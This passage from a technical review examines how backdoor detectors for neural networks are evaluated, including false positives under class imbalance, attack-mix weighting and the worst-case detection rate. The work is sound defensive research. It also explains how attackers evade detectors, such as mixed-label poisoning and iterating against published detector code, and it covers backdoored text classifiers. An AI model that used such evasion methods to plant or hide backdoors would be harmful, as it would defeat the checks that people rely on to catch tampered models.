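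The most extensive experiments are at the dataset level. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe their work as the first in-depth study of how class imbalance affects backdoor vulnerability. They kept one class large, shrank the other nine equally, and relabelled some images from the small classes as the large one. The table gives their results on MNIST for a patch trigger. SCALE-UP tests whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied.

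| Ratio of largest to smallest class | Activation clustering: TPR | Activation clustering: FPR | SCALE-UP: TPR | SCALE-UP: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 100.0% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

As the imbalance ratio rose to 100, activation clustering missed more poisoned images, while SCALE-UP flagged more clean ones. At 200, both methods flagged almost nothing. Too little data could also be a cause, because a ratio of 200 leaves only about 30 images in each small MNIST class. A network trained on so few examples of a digit may behave oddly even if the other classes are just as small.

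On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues compared 12 existing defences against ten attacks. At a ratio of two, TED, which follows an image's activations from layer to layer, had the highest average true positive rate (TPR) of the 12. When the ratio rose to 100, TED's average TPR fell from 88% to 60% and its average false positive rate rose from 12% to 19%. The TPR of the researchers' own detector, RPP, fell from 91% to 71%.

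RPP adds random noise to an image, measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, and flags the image if they barely change. It sets its threshold from clean images with a similar class balance. Lin and colleagues report a threshold of around 0.5 for balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. Using the balanced-data threshold on the imbalanced data would probably flag a large share of the clean images.

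### Activation clustering on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, tested activation clustering on both datasets, with the following results.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-10: FPR | GTSRB: TPR | GTSRB: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.5% | 31.1% | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
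| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 100.0% | 31.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.2% | 32.4% | 0.4% | 25.9% |
| ISSBA (faint, input-specific) | 99.9% | 34.2% | 99.1% | 17.5% |
| IAD (visible, input-specific) | 83.0% | 31.3% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| Average | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |

Activation clustering flagged nearly all the triggered images on CIFAR-10, but also almost a third of the clean ones. On GTSRB, it missed nearly all the triggered images in four of the six attacks.

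The comparison can't isolate the effect of GTSRB's uneven classes. The datasets also differ in subject and number of classes, and Jebreel and colleagues used a different architecture for each, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB. Two results suggest that imbalance isn't the whole explanation. Activation clustering caught 99.1% of ISSBA images on GTSRB, and in the MNIST experiments by Lin and colleagues, an imbalance ratio of ten lowered its TPR by less than five points.

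Another explanation, from Jebreel and colleagues, is that activation clustering normally uses the layer just before the final fully connected layers, where clean and triggered GTSRB images often had similar activations. Their method compares images at earlier layers when those separate the two groups better. It caught all the triggered GTSRB images, with an average false positive rate of 5.9%.

Activation clustering can fail when a dataset has many classes, even if the classes are equal in size. Common versions of the method split each class into two clusters and treat the smaller one as poisoned. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, the target class contains 5,000 genuine images and 2,500 poisoned ones. In a dataset with 43 equal classes, each class has only 2.3% of the images, so at the same poisoning rate the poisoned images would outnumber the genuine ones by about two to one.

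A small target class makes this worse. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) notes that poisoned images then dominate the class. On GTSRB, a 5% poisoning rate means about 1,960 poisoned images, while the smallest class has 210 genuine ones. This may not explain the results above, because Jebreel and colleagues scored incoming test images rather than training images.

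### The effect of the number of classes

A model-level detector that examines every class has more chances to raise a false alarm when there are more classes. If each clean class has a chance q of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm on a clean network with K classes is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask size is more than about two standard deviations below the median. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values are that low. At that rate, a clean network has a 21% chance of a false alarm with ten classes and a 63% chance with 43.

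These figures are for an ideal case in which mask sizes are independent and normally distributed, and the detector uses their true centre and spread. In practice, mask sizes can't be negative, similar classes such as two speed-limit signs probably have similar masks, and a ten-class network provides only ten values for estimating the spread.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested 30 clean networks for each dataset except Tiny ImageNet, for which they tested ten. Their results allow a rough check. ABS, the neuron-stimulation method, is included for comparison.

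| Dataset | Classes | Calculated false alarms | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 43% | 7% | 13% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse raised many false alarms on every dataset, but the rate did not rise as steeply with the number of classes as the calculation suggests. The ten false alarms on 30 GTSRB networks are consistent with a true rate between 17% and 53%, so the calculated 63% is probably too high. The comparison is rough, partly because Neural Cleanse had ten times as many clean images on CIFAR-10 as on the other datasets.

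The original Neural Cleanse experiments also gave a mixed result. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the calculation predicts about 29 false alarms among the clean classes. Wang and colleagues found 23 in the backdoored network and none in the clean one. The backdoor may have made other classes easier to reach too, but one network of each kind is too few to tell.

A tester can correct for the number of classes by raising the threshold. Under the same assumptions, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% per network requires an anomaly index threshold of 2.57 for ten classes, 3.04 for 43 and 3.47 for 200. Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more backdoors. In the TrojanZoo experiments, networks with the Latent Backdoor attack had an average index of 2.12, so nearly all would be judged clean even at the lowest of these thresholds.

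MM-BD's threshold applies to the whole network and should give an FPR of 5% for any number of classes, but the measured rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.3%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the excess to estimating the normal range from only nine values. Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the TPR from 91.3% to 82.3%.

They expected fewer false alarms on datasets with more classes, and suggest that class imbalance might explain the three false alarms on GTSRB. But elsewhere they cite the GTSRB results as evidence that MM-BD tolerates moderate imbalance. The 60 clean networks for GTSRB and CIFAR-100 produced only those three false alarms, which is too few to support either reading. Chance alone would put all three in the same dataset about 24% of the time.

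### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a trigger-like shortcut that a network learns from ordinary data, without an attacker. For example, a network trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues imagine a network that learns from aerial photographs to associate football pitches with schools. Building a pitch on a military base could then disguise it as a school. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that somebody intended it.

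TrojAI staff first took each team's best detector in a round and listed the clean networks that at least half of those detectors flagged as backdoored. In the five image-classification rounds, they listed 27 of 518 clean networks, from seven of 50 in round 1 to one of 108 in round 11.

Such agreement doesn't prove that a network has a shortcut. If four detectors each flagged a random 10% of clean networks, at least two would agree on about 5% of them, which is close to the overall figure of 27 in 518.

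The staff then compared the listed networks with random selections of clean networks from the same round. In round 4, the only property that stood out was adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered images. It tended to be stronger in the six listed networks than in the rest. TrojAI had used this training partly to reduce false positives, but it may have made some networks more likely to be falsely flagged. However, many networks with equally strong training were not on the list. The staff also tested each property separately at a 95% threshold, which an irrelevant property would pass about one time in 20.

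Training data may also matter. In round 5, which covered text classifiers, half of the 36 listed networks were trained on the same dataset, one of 11. The staff did not establish whether that dataset creates shortcuts or is just unfamiliar to the detectors.

In a second study, the staff searched for shortcuts directly by optimising patches to make each round 11 network misclassify traffic signs. They made five attempts at each combination of patch size and position. Large patches worked well on clean and backdoored networks alike, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which resembled TrojAI's planted polygon triggers, were less effective.

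On backdoored networks, some of the small patches had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. Many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches sent images to that trigger's target class. Without the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored networks gave similar results, and the patches were weaker than planted triggers, which almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort TrojAI's scores.

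That conclusion is well supported only for round 11, where just one clean network had fooled at least half of the detectors. The staff did not report whether detectors wrongly flagged the networks with the most effective patches. They also did not run the patch search on the networks listed in earlier rounds, so it is unknown whether those contained shortcuts.

A patch search also can't find every kind of shortcut. In an exploratory study of satellite photographs, TrojAI staff found that a network's error rate on military facilities was very different for photographs taken between 8 and 9 a.m. They picked that hour from many possible time windows because it gave the largest difference, so the size of the effect is probably exaggerated.

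### Whether flagging such a network is an error

In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues argue that false alarms on individual classes aren't a problem in practice. Besides the 23 false alarms in one face-recognition network, they found one in another. They say these classes are more vulnerable than the rest, so the alarm is a useful warning. They also say their repair method can fix these classes without harming the network's accuracy.

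Both of those networks had a backdoor, so the verdict on each was right even though some of the flagged classes were wrong. A false alarm on a clean network could lead the user to discard a sound product or accuse an honest supplier.

Neural Cleanse only compares the classes of one network with one another, so an alarm also doesn't show that a class is easy to attack in absolute terms. In the invented example, the flagged class needed a mask of 60 pixels, almost four times the area of a 4 × 4 patch. Neural Cleanse would not have flagged it if every other class in the network had needed a mask of about the same size.

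MM-BD can raise an alarm with even less evidence of a usable trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra term that increased one class's lead over the others. The network had a normal accuracy of 91.4%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They point out that an honest developer would have no reason to train a network this way. MM-BD correctly detected an unusual output score, but nobody had shown that a small change to an ordinary image could exploit it.

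Whether the alarm is an error depends on what the detector is meant to find. If it is meant to find tampering, flagging a natural trojan is a false positive, and TrojAI scored it that way. The alarm may be correct if the detector is meant to find networks that an attacker could control with a small patch. To show that it is, testers would need to try the recovered pattern on new images and report its size and ASR. They could then count clean networks with a small, reliable pattern separately from the other false alarms, without relabelling them as backdoored.

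### Choosing the clean networks for a test

A detector's FPR on one kind of clean network can't be assumed to hold for other kinds, so a useful test set would include several architectures, ordinary and adversarial training, and both balanced and imbalanced classes. For imbalanced data, testers should vary which class is largest and include networks trained with reweighted sampling, a common remedy that draws images from small classes more often. FPRs should be reported separately for datasets with different numbers of classes, because the same threshold may give a different FPR on each.

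The backdoored networks should vary in the same ways as the clean ones, so that the two groups differ only in the backdoor. Testers should also include clean networks in which one class has as many extra images as poisoning would add. If a detector flags these networks as often as backdoored ones, it is probably responding to class size.

Three architectures, three training methods and three levels of class balance give 27 combinations, so testing 20 clean networks for each would mean training 540. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 20 networks for a combination, its true FPR for that combination could still be as high as 16.8%.

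A smaller design uses five networks for each combination, or 135 in total. Five networks are too few to estimate the false positive rate for a single combination, but there are 45 for each architecture, training method and level of class balance. If a detector raises no false alarms on the 45 networks with the most uneven classes, its true false positive rate on that mixture of networks is probably below 8%.

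## How the choice of attacks changes the average

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is usually an average over several attacks, so it depends on the attack mix, meaning the attacks in the test set and their weights. Attack coverage is the range of attacks in the mix.

### Five dimensions of attack coverage

Attacks differ in at least five ways, and a detector may be sensitive to any of them.

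| Dimension | Common choice in tests | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type | Small visible patch | Blended image, colour filter, warp, input-specific pattern |
| Label mapping | All-to-one | One-to-one, all-to-all |
| Poisoning rate | 1% or 5% | 0.1% or less, 10% or more |
| Labels on poisoned images | Wrong (dirty-label) | Correct (clean-label), or some of each |
| Training procedure | Ordinary training on the poisoned data | Adversarial training, training that the attacker controls |

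The number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of its coverage. Suppose a test uses ten trigger types, all with an all-to-one mapping, a 5% poisoning rate, wrong labels and ordinary training. It varies only trigger type, one of five dimensions, so a high score is no evidence that the detector works on one-to-one backdoors or at lower poisoning rates. A test with five attacks could vary all five dimensions.

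The choice of attack can limit how the model is trained and how many images are poisoned. The WaNet warping attack normally requires control of the training process, and a clean-label attack can't poison more images than the target class contains. Comparing a patch attack with a warping attack may therefore also compare two training procedures.

### A ranking that depends on the mix

If attack a makes up a share wₐ of the backdoored networks, the overall TPR is

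TPR = Σₐ wₐ · TPRₐ

Suppose detector A catches 98% of networks with patch triggers and 40% of those with warping triggers, while detector B catches 80% of both. A test uses five attacks, with the same number of networks for each.

| Patch attacks | Warping attacks | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 98.0% | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 86.4% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 74.8% | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 63.2% | 80% |

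A's average is 6.4 points higher with four patch attacks and one warping attack, but 16.8 points lower with two patch attacks and three warping attacks. A has the higher average whenever patch attacks account for more than 40/58, or about 69%, of the backdoored networks.

Changing how much each attack counts toward the average can reverse the ranking of two detectors only if each is better on at least one attack. If detector A caught more networks than detector B on every attack, it would have the higher average in any mix. Readers can check this when a paper reports results for each attack separately.

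Weighting all attacks equally favours whichever kind of trigger has the most variants. In the test with four patch attacks, patches have 80% of the weight. Averaging within each trigger family and then across the two families gives A 69% and B 80%. The result still depends on how the testers define a family.

Weighting each attack by how often attackers use it would give the average a clearer meaning, but nobody has good data on this. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can choose the attack it detects least well, which is a reason to report the detector's lowest score on any attack.

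### Pooled AUROC is also a weighted average

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of backdoored networks in the test set, but it does depend on the attack mix. Let sᵢ be the suspicion scores of n backdoored networks and cⱼ the scores of m clean ones. For each pair, let φ be 1 if the backdoored network has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average of φ over all pairs:

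AUROC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢ, cⱼ)

Suppose that nₐ of the backdoored networks carry attack a. Grouping the pairs by attack gives

AUROC = Σₐ (nₐ/n) · [ (1/nₐm) Σ_{i in a} Σⱼ φ(sᵢ, cⱼ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the AUROC for attack a alone, measured against the same clean networks. Therefore

AUROC = Σₐ wₐ · AUROCₐ, where wₐ = nₐ/n

This result is exact for any test set, however the scores are distributed. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on patches and 0.60 on warps, its pooled AUROC is 0.912 with four patch attacks and one warping attack, but 0.756 with two patch attacks and three warping attacks. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on both types would rank below it on the first set of attacks and above it on the second.

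The proof requires every attack to share one set of clean networks and one scale of scores. Otherwise, the pooled AUROC can be lower than the AUROC on every dataset in the pool. Suppose a tester pools two datasets of equal size. In the first, all clean networks score 1 and all backdoored networks score 2. In the second, all clean networks score 3 and all backdoored networks score 4. Each dataset alone has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the backdoored networks that score 2 rank below the clean networks that score 3.

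Balanced accuracy and the TPR at a fixed false positive rate are also weighted averages of their per-attack values, provided that one threshold applies to all attacks. Average precision isn't, because the precision measured at one backdoored network depends on how many others rank above it.

### The attacks that published tests use

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and recorded the attacks used in each. Most papers tested between one and five. BadNets and Blend, the two earliest attacks, were the most common. The survey includes papers up to 2025, but none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. The newest of them is SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, while the reference list of *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* gives 2019.

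Most tests in the surveyed papers use visible triggers and wrong labels. About 58% of the papers include an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. The share is roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures cover every kind of defence, including methods that remove backdoors or prevent them during training, so the shares for detectors alone could differ.

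Abad and colleagues recommend choosing a diverse set of attacks instead of simply adding more. They point out that an attack can be hard to notice in one place and easy to notice in another. WaNet's changes are hard to see in the image but show up in the network's internal features, while Adap-Blend's are easier to see in the image than to detect in those features. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well their attacks were hidden.

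The survey's own experiments mainly measure backdoor removal, but they suggest that how much the trigger matters depends on the dataset. On MNIST, results differed little between BadNets, Blend and WaNet. On CIFAR-100, two of the defences almost eliminated backdoors with simple triggers, but a clean-label attack called Narcissus was much harder to remove without severely reducing the network's accuracy on clean inputs.

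They also found that a defence that works against difficult attacks can still fail against easy ones. Compatibility clustering, for example, left BadNets with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. A test using only sophisticated attacks would miss this failure.

Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, UNICORN and BAN, on only ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. On MNIST the Narcissus backdoor hardly worked, so the low detection rate there doesn't show a weakness in the detectors.

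### Class subspace orthogonalization and weak attacks

Many backdoor detectors calculate a score for each class and look for an outlier. A trigger can give its target class an extreme score, but a clean class with very distinctive features can get one too. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) try to remove the contribution of those ordinary features with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO).

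CSO first uses a few clean images of a class to learn which internal features identify it. It then penalises the detector for relying on those features. For MM-BD, which searches for the input that gives a class its largest lead over the others, the modified search for class t minimises

−[ gₜ(z) − max_{k≠t} gₖ(z) ] + λCₜ(z)

Here z is the input, gₖ is the network's raw score for class k, and Cₜ measures how closely the internal features of z resemble the ordinary features of class t. The penalty should greatly reduce the lead of a clean class, but a target class can keep much of its lead because the trigger offers another way to reach that class.

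For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks and compared them with ten clean ones. They ran each detector five times on every network and counted a detection only if the detector also named the correct target class. To make the test difficult, they used roughly the lowest poisoning rate that gave each attack an ASR of about 90%.

The next table gives the averages of their CIFAR-10 results for eight all-to-one attacks. Four attacks use simple triggers: a patch, a faint chessboard pattern, a one-pixel change and a blended patch. The other four are an attack with an input-specific trigger, a label-consistent (clean-label) attack, WaNet, and Bpp, which reduces the range of colours in the image.

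| Detector | Clean networks flagged | Four simple triggers | Other four attacks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 55.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 93.0% | 19.0% | 56.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 93.0% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 95.0% | 49.0% | 72.0% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 98.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |

Neural Cleanse and UNICORN have almost the same average over all eight attacks, but Neural Cleanse leads by 38 points on the four simple triggers and trails by 33.5 on the other four attacks. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD would score about the same in a test with only the simple triggers, although MM-BD is far ahead on the other four.

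The groups differ in more than the trigger. Yang and colleagues used a slightly different architecture for WaNet, the input-specific attack and Bpp, and the poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Each result is also based on only ten backdoored networks, despite the 50 runs, so a measured TPR of 50% is consistent with a true TPR from 19% to 81%.

Attacks with the same name can also differ. In this experiment, "blend" meant a 3 × 3 patch mixed into the image at 20% strength, not a second picture spread over the whole image.

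### Which comparisons of poisoning rates are like for like

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, UNICORN detected 54% of the networks with BadNets patches and BTI-DBF detected 72%. The detectors' original papers reported 95% and 100% at a rate of 5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower poisoning rate.

The comparison can't establish that the poisoning rate caused the difference, because the earlier figures come from other researchers' networks and experimental settings, which may also differ in other ways. The published version of BTI-DBF always reports a backdoor, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold. At the threshold that gave 72%, BTI-DBF still flagged every clean network. The 72% therefore measures how often it named the right target class in a backdoored network, not how well it distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones. With a stricter threshold, it flagged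 60% of clean networks and its detection rate fell to 12%.

The same study's results for MM-BD, with and without CSO, are a fairer test of the poisoning rate's effect. Yang and colleagues repeated four of the all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10%.

| Attack | Lower rate | MM-BD, lower rate | MM-BD, 10% | With CSO, lower rate | With CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
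| Input-specific | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Detection improved in every case. The changes for WaNet and the input-specific attack are too small to be reliable with so few networks, but those for the label-consistent attack and Bpp are large. Bpp already had an ASR of 99.6% at the lower rate, so a weak backdoor can't explain why MM-BD missed it every time, and an attacker would have had little reason to poison more images.

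A detector and its CSO version can also be compared directly, since both were tested on the same networks. In the table, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate at the lower poisoning rates from 30% to 76% on the label-consistent attack and from 0% to 36% on Bpp. It made no clear difference on WaNet.

More poisoning doesn't always make detection easier. Yang and colleagues also designed a mixed-label attack with one source class and one target class. The attacker adds the trigger to images from the source class and relabels them as the target class. The attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger outside the source class. The wrongly labelled images made up 0.1% of the training data throughout the next experiment.

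| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | ASR | Detection by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 96% |
| 0.05% of the data | 93.6% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 92.1% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 87.1% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 88.9% | 46% |

The total poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the detection rate fell by half and the attack success rate fell only slightly. Describing these five attacks only by their total poisoning rate would make the hardest one to detect look like the easiest.

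How difficult an attack is to detect also depends on the dataset. The original MM-BD detected the chessboard trigger in every run on CIFAR-10 but in only 10% of runs on GTSRB. For Bpp, which was used at a 1% rate on both datasets, it detected none of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB. The chessboard networks had different architectures on the two datasets, so the images may not be the only cause. Still, a tester who used the CIFAR-10 results to choose a few difficult attacks would have left out the chessboard trigger, which MM-BD handled worst on GTSRB.

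Detection rates vary just as much among clean-label attacks. In further CIFAR-10 tests, MM-BD detected all the networks backdoored with SIG and 76% of those with Refool, which imitates reflections, but only 16% of those with Narcissus. Results on one of these attacks can't represent the whole category, and SIG, which many papers use, was the easiest of the three to detect.

### BARBIE's results by attack category

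Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE against 14 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained 200 backdoored networks for each attack and dataset, and 200 clean networks for each dataset. The table averages the published TPRs over the attacks and datasets in each category. FreeEagle, the strongest of the older detectors in this test, builds internal representations for each class and looks for unusual outputs.

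| Attack category | Attacks | BARBIE | FreeEagle | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger works on every source class | 6 | 98.9% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 18.5% |
| Trigger works on one source class | 4 | 95.9% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.7% |
| Input-specific trigger | 2 | 100.0% | 56.8% | 44.6% | 7.9% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 99.6% | 88.1% | 54.0% | 32.3% |
| All attacks | 14 | 98.3% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 16.5% |

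BARBIE had a false positive rate (FPR) between 0.3% and 3.7%, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that its TPR was higher than FreeEagle's by 17.05, 27.72, 43.17 and 11.48 percentage points in the four categories.

ABS and FreeEagle are only 3.4 points apart on triggers that work on every source class, but 42.9 points apart on triggers that work on just one. Six of the 14 attacks use the first kind of trigger and four use the second, so the overall average depends partly on how many variants of each kind Zhang and colleagues included.

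Some of these results isolate the effect of the label mapping, because the architecture and the kind of trigger stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, restricting the trigger to one source class reduced the TPR of ABS from 98.9% to 8.4%, that of FreeEagle from 100% to 65.8%, and that of BARBIE from 100% to 92.8%.

The researchers' choice of thresholds probably didn't cause BARBIE's lead. For most of the rival detectors, they used 30% of the clean and backdoored networks to find a threshold with a high TPR and an FPR below 5%. The FPRs of these detectors differ from attack to attack, which suggests that the researchers set a separate threshold for each attack. The rivals' thresholds were therefore based on information about the attacks that BARBIE's ranges did not use.

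Results from different studies are hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name. For all-to-one patches on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had a TPR of 8.2% and an FPR of 5.3% in the BARBIE experiments, but a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 28% in those by Yang and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used different network architectures. Neither TPR is a general detection rate for patch triggers.

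### TRODO and the training procedure

The attacker's training procedure can affect detection even when the trigger and label mapping stay the same. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* compares detectors on networks produced by ordinary and adversarial training. For each combination of dataset and label mapping, the test had 160 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each of eight attacks. The table gives the average accuracy over five image datasets. UMD is a detector designed for many kinds of label mapping.

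| Detector | All-to-one, ordinary | All-to-one, adversarial | All-to-all, ordinary | All-to-all, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.0% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 29.3% |

TRODO does best in all four columns, but the order of the other detectors changes. MM-BD is three points ahead of FreeEagle on all-to-one attacks with ordinary training and ten points behind with adversarial training. UMD is second on all-to-all attacks, although it trails both MM-BD and FreeEagle on all-to-one attacks with ordinary training.

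The paper claims an improvement of 24.8 points on adversarially trained networks, which is TRODO's lead over ABS in the second column. FreeEagle did better than ABS there, and TRODO leads it by 15.0 points.

The lowest accuracies may not reflect the attacks alone. Half of the networks were clean, so guessing would score 50%. If accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts, a score of 30.4% means that ABS had an FPR about 39 points higher than its TPR. Missed backdoors alone can't push accuracy below 50%, so ABS must also have flagged clean networks. Separate error rates for clean and backdoored networks would show how much of each drop came from the attacks.

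TRODO's advantage was smaller on networks its designers had not built. On image classifiers from TrojAI, its accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 86.2% in the earlier rounds and was 61.3% in round 11. K-Arm, an older detector that searches for triggers, did better than TRODO in three of the five rounds where both have results. The TrojAI networks differ from the designers' own in their images and architectures as well as their attacks, so the attack mix may explain only part of the drop.

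Zhang and colleagues also tested self-supervised training, in which a network first learns to represent images without labels and a small classifier then learns the labels. After they adjusted BARBIE for this setting, it caught at least 97.8% of networks backdoored with the BadEncoder attack. It caught only 74.4% and 86.0% on two datasets with DRUPE, an attack that makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. FreeEagle caught 0.1% to 46.9% in the same tests.

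*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of training intensity more directly, by putting backdoors into a small text classifier at three training intensities. Moderate training used a 3% poisoning rate and stopped once the ASR reached 70%. Gentle training used a 0.5% poisoning rate, a lower learning rate and the same stopping rule, while aggressive training kept the 3% rate but used a higher learning rate and 200 passes through the data. Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, gentle and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the detection rate of a classifier trained on weight statistics fell from 100% to 0%. Yan and colleagues suggest that gentle training leaves the real trigger with too weak an effect for a search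 to recognise it, while aggressive training removes the gradients that would lead the search to it. The main results cover only backdoored models, so they don't show whether false alarms also changed.

### Covering more combinations with fewer networks

A test can't include every combination of these choices. Five trigger types, three label mappings, three poisoning rates, two kinds of labelling and two training procedures give 180 combinations, though some, such as a clean-label attack with an all-to-all mapping, may not be feasible. Training 20 backdoored networks for each combination would require 3,600 networks and take 18,000 to 36,000 processor-hours at TrojAI's rate of 5 to 10 hours per network.

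Changing one property at a time requires far fewer backdoored networks. A basic attack and ten variations would need 220. This design shows clearly which property affects the detector, but it assumes that each property has a similar effect whatever the others are.

The CIFAR-10 results from Yang and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. With a patch trigger, changing from an all-to-one to a one-to-one mapping reduced MM-BD's detection rate from 82% to 66%. With WaNet, the same change reduced the rate from 90% to zero, whereas a drop similar to the patch trigger's would have left it at about 74%. The poisoning rate was 5% for both mappings, and the one-to-one WaNet backdoor had a higher ASR than the all-to-one version, 91% against 84%.

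A compromise is to include every feasible pair of choices at least once, such as a warping trigger with a one-to-one mapping. Fifteen combinations can be enough for the five dimensions above, which means 300 backdoored networks. Such a test would have included the combination that MM-BD missed, but it wouldn't have shown which property caused the failure, because several properties change from one combination to the next. To find the cause, testers would have to train more networks that differ from the missed ones in a single property.

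## Average performance against the worst tested attack

A reader can summarise a detector's results on several attacks by their mean or by their minimum. Suppose a tester fixes the false positive rate (FPR) and measures the true positive rate TPRₐ for each attack a on a list. Three quantities are of interest:

mean = the weighted average of TPRₐ over the list

tested minimum = the lowest TPRₐ on the list

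true minimum = the lowest TPRₐ over every attack that anyone could build

The mean is at least as high as the tested minimum, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The tested minimum is at least as high as the true minimum, because the tested attacks are among the possible ones. Both are therefore upper limits on the true minimum, which no test can measure, but the mean is a looser limit.

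The next table compares two invented detectors with the same FPR, tested on ten attacks.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR on each of nine attacks | 99% | 88% |
| TPR on the tenth attack | 10% | 88% |
| Mean | 90.1% | 88% |
| Minimum | 10% | 88% |
| Evasion rate if the attacker picks an attack at random | 9.9% | 12% |
| Evasion rate if the attacker picks the best attack | 90% | 12% |

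A detects slightly more backdoors than B when attackers pick an attack at random, but far fewer when they use the tenth attack. If a share s of attackers use the tenth attack and the rest pick at random, A detects 90.1% − 80.1% × s of the backdoors. This falls below B's 88% once s exceeds 2.6%, so a small share of well-informed attackers is enough to make B the better choice.

A mean sets a lower limit on the minimum, because in the worst case all the misses come from one attack. With k equally weighted attacks,

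minimum ≥ 1 − k(1 − mean)

A mean of 99% over ten attacks guarantees a minimum of at least 90%. A mean of 90.1% guarantees only 1%.

### The argument for reporting the minimum

Attackers choose their own attacks and have no reason to follow the weights a tester uses to average a detector's performance across attacks.

Attackers can also learn which attacks work, because researchers often publish a detector's code and its results on each attack. An attacker with the code can train backdoored networks, run the detector on each, and release the first that passes. If each network independently has a chance 1 − TPR of passing, this takes 1/(1 − TPR) networks on average. The average is 1.1 networks against detector A, using the tenth attack, and 8.3 against detector B. Such an attacker will eventually evade the detector, and the minimum TPR determines how many networks they must train on average.

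The last premise is that the harm doesn't depend on the attack used. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is equally dangerous whether the trigger was a sticker or a warp. If all three premises hold, attackers will use the attack with the lowest TPR, and the mean describes a situation the defender won't face.

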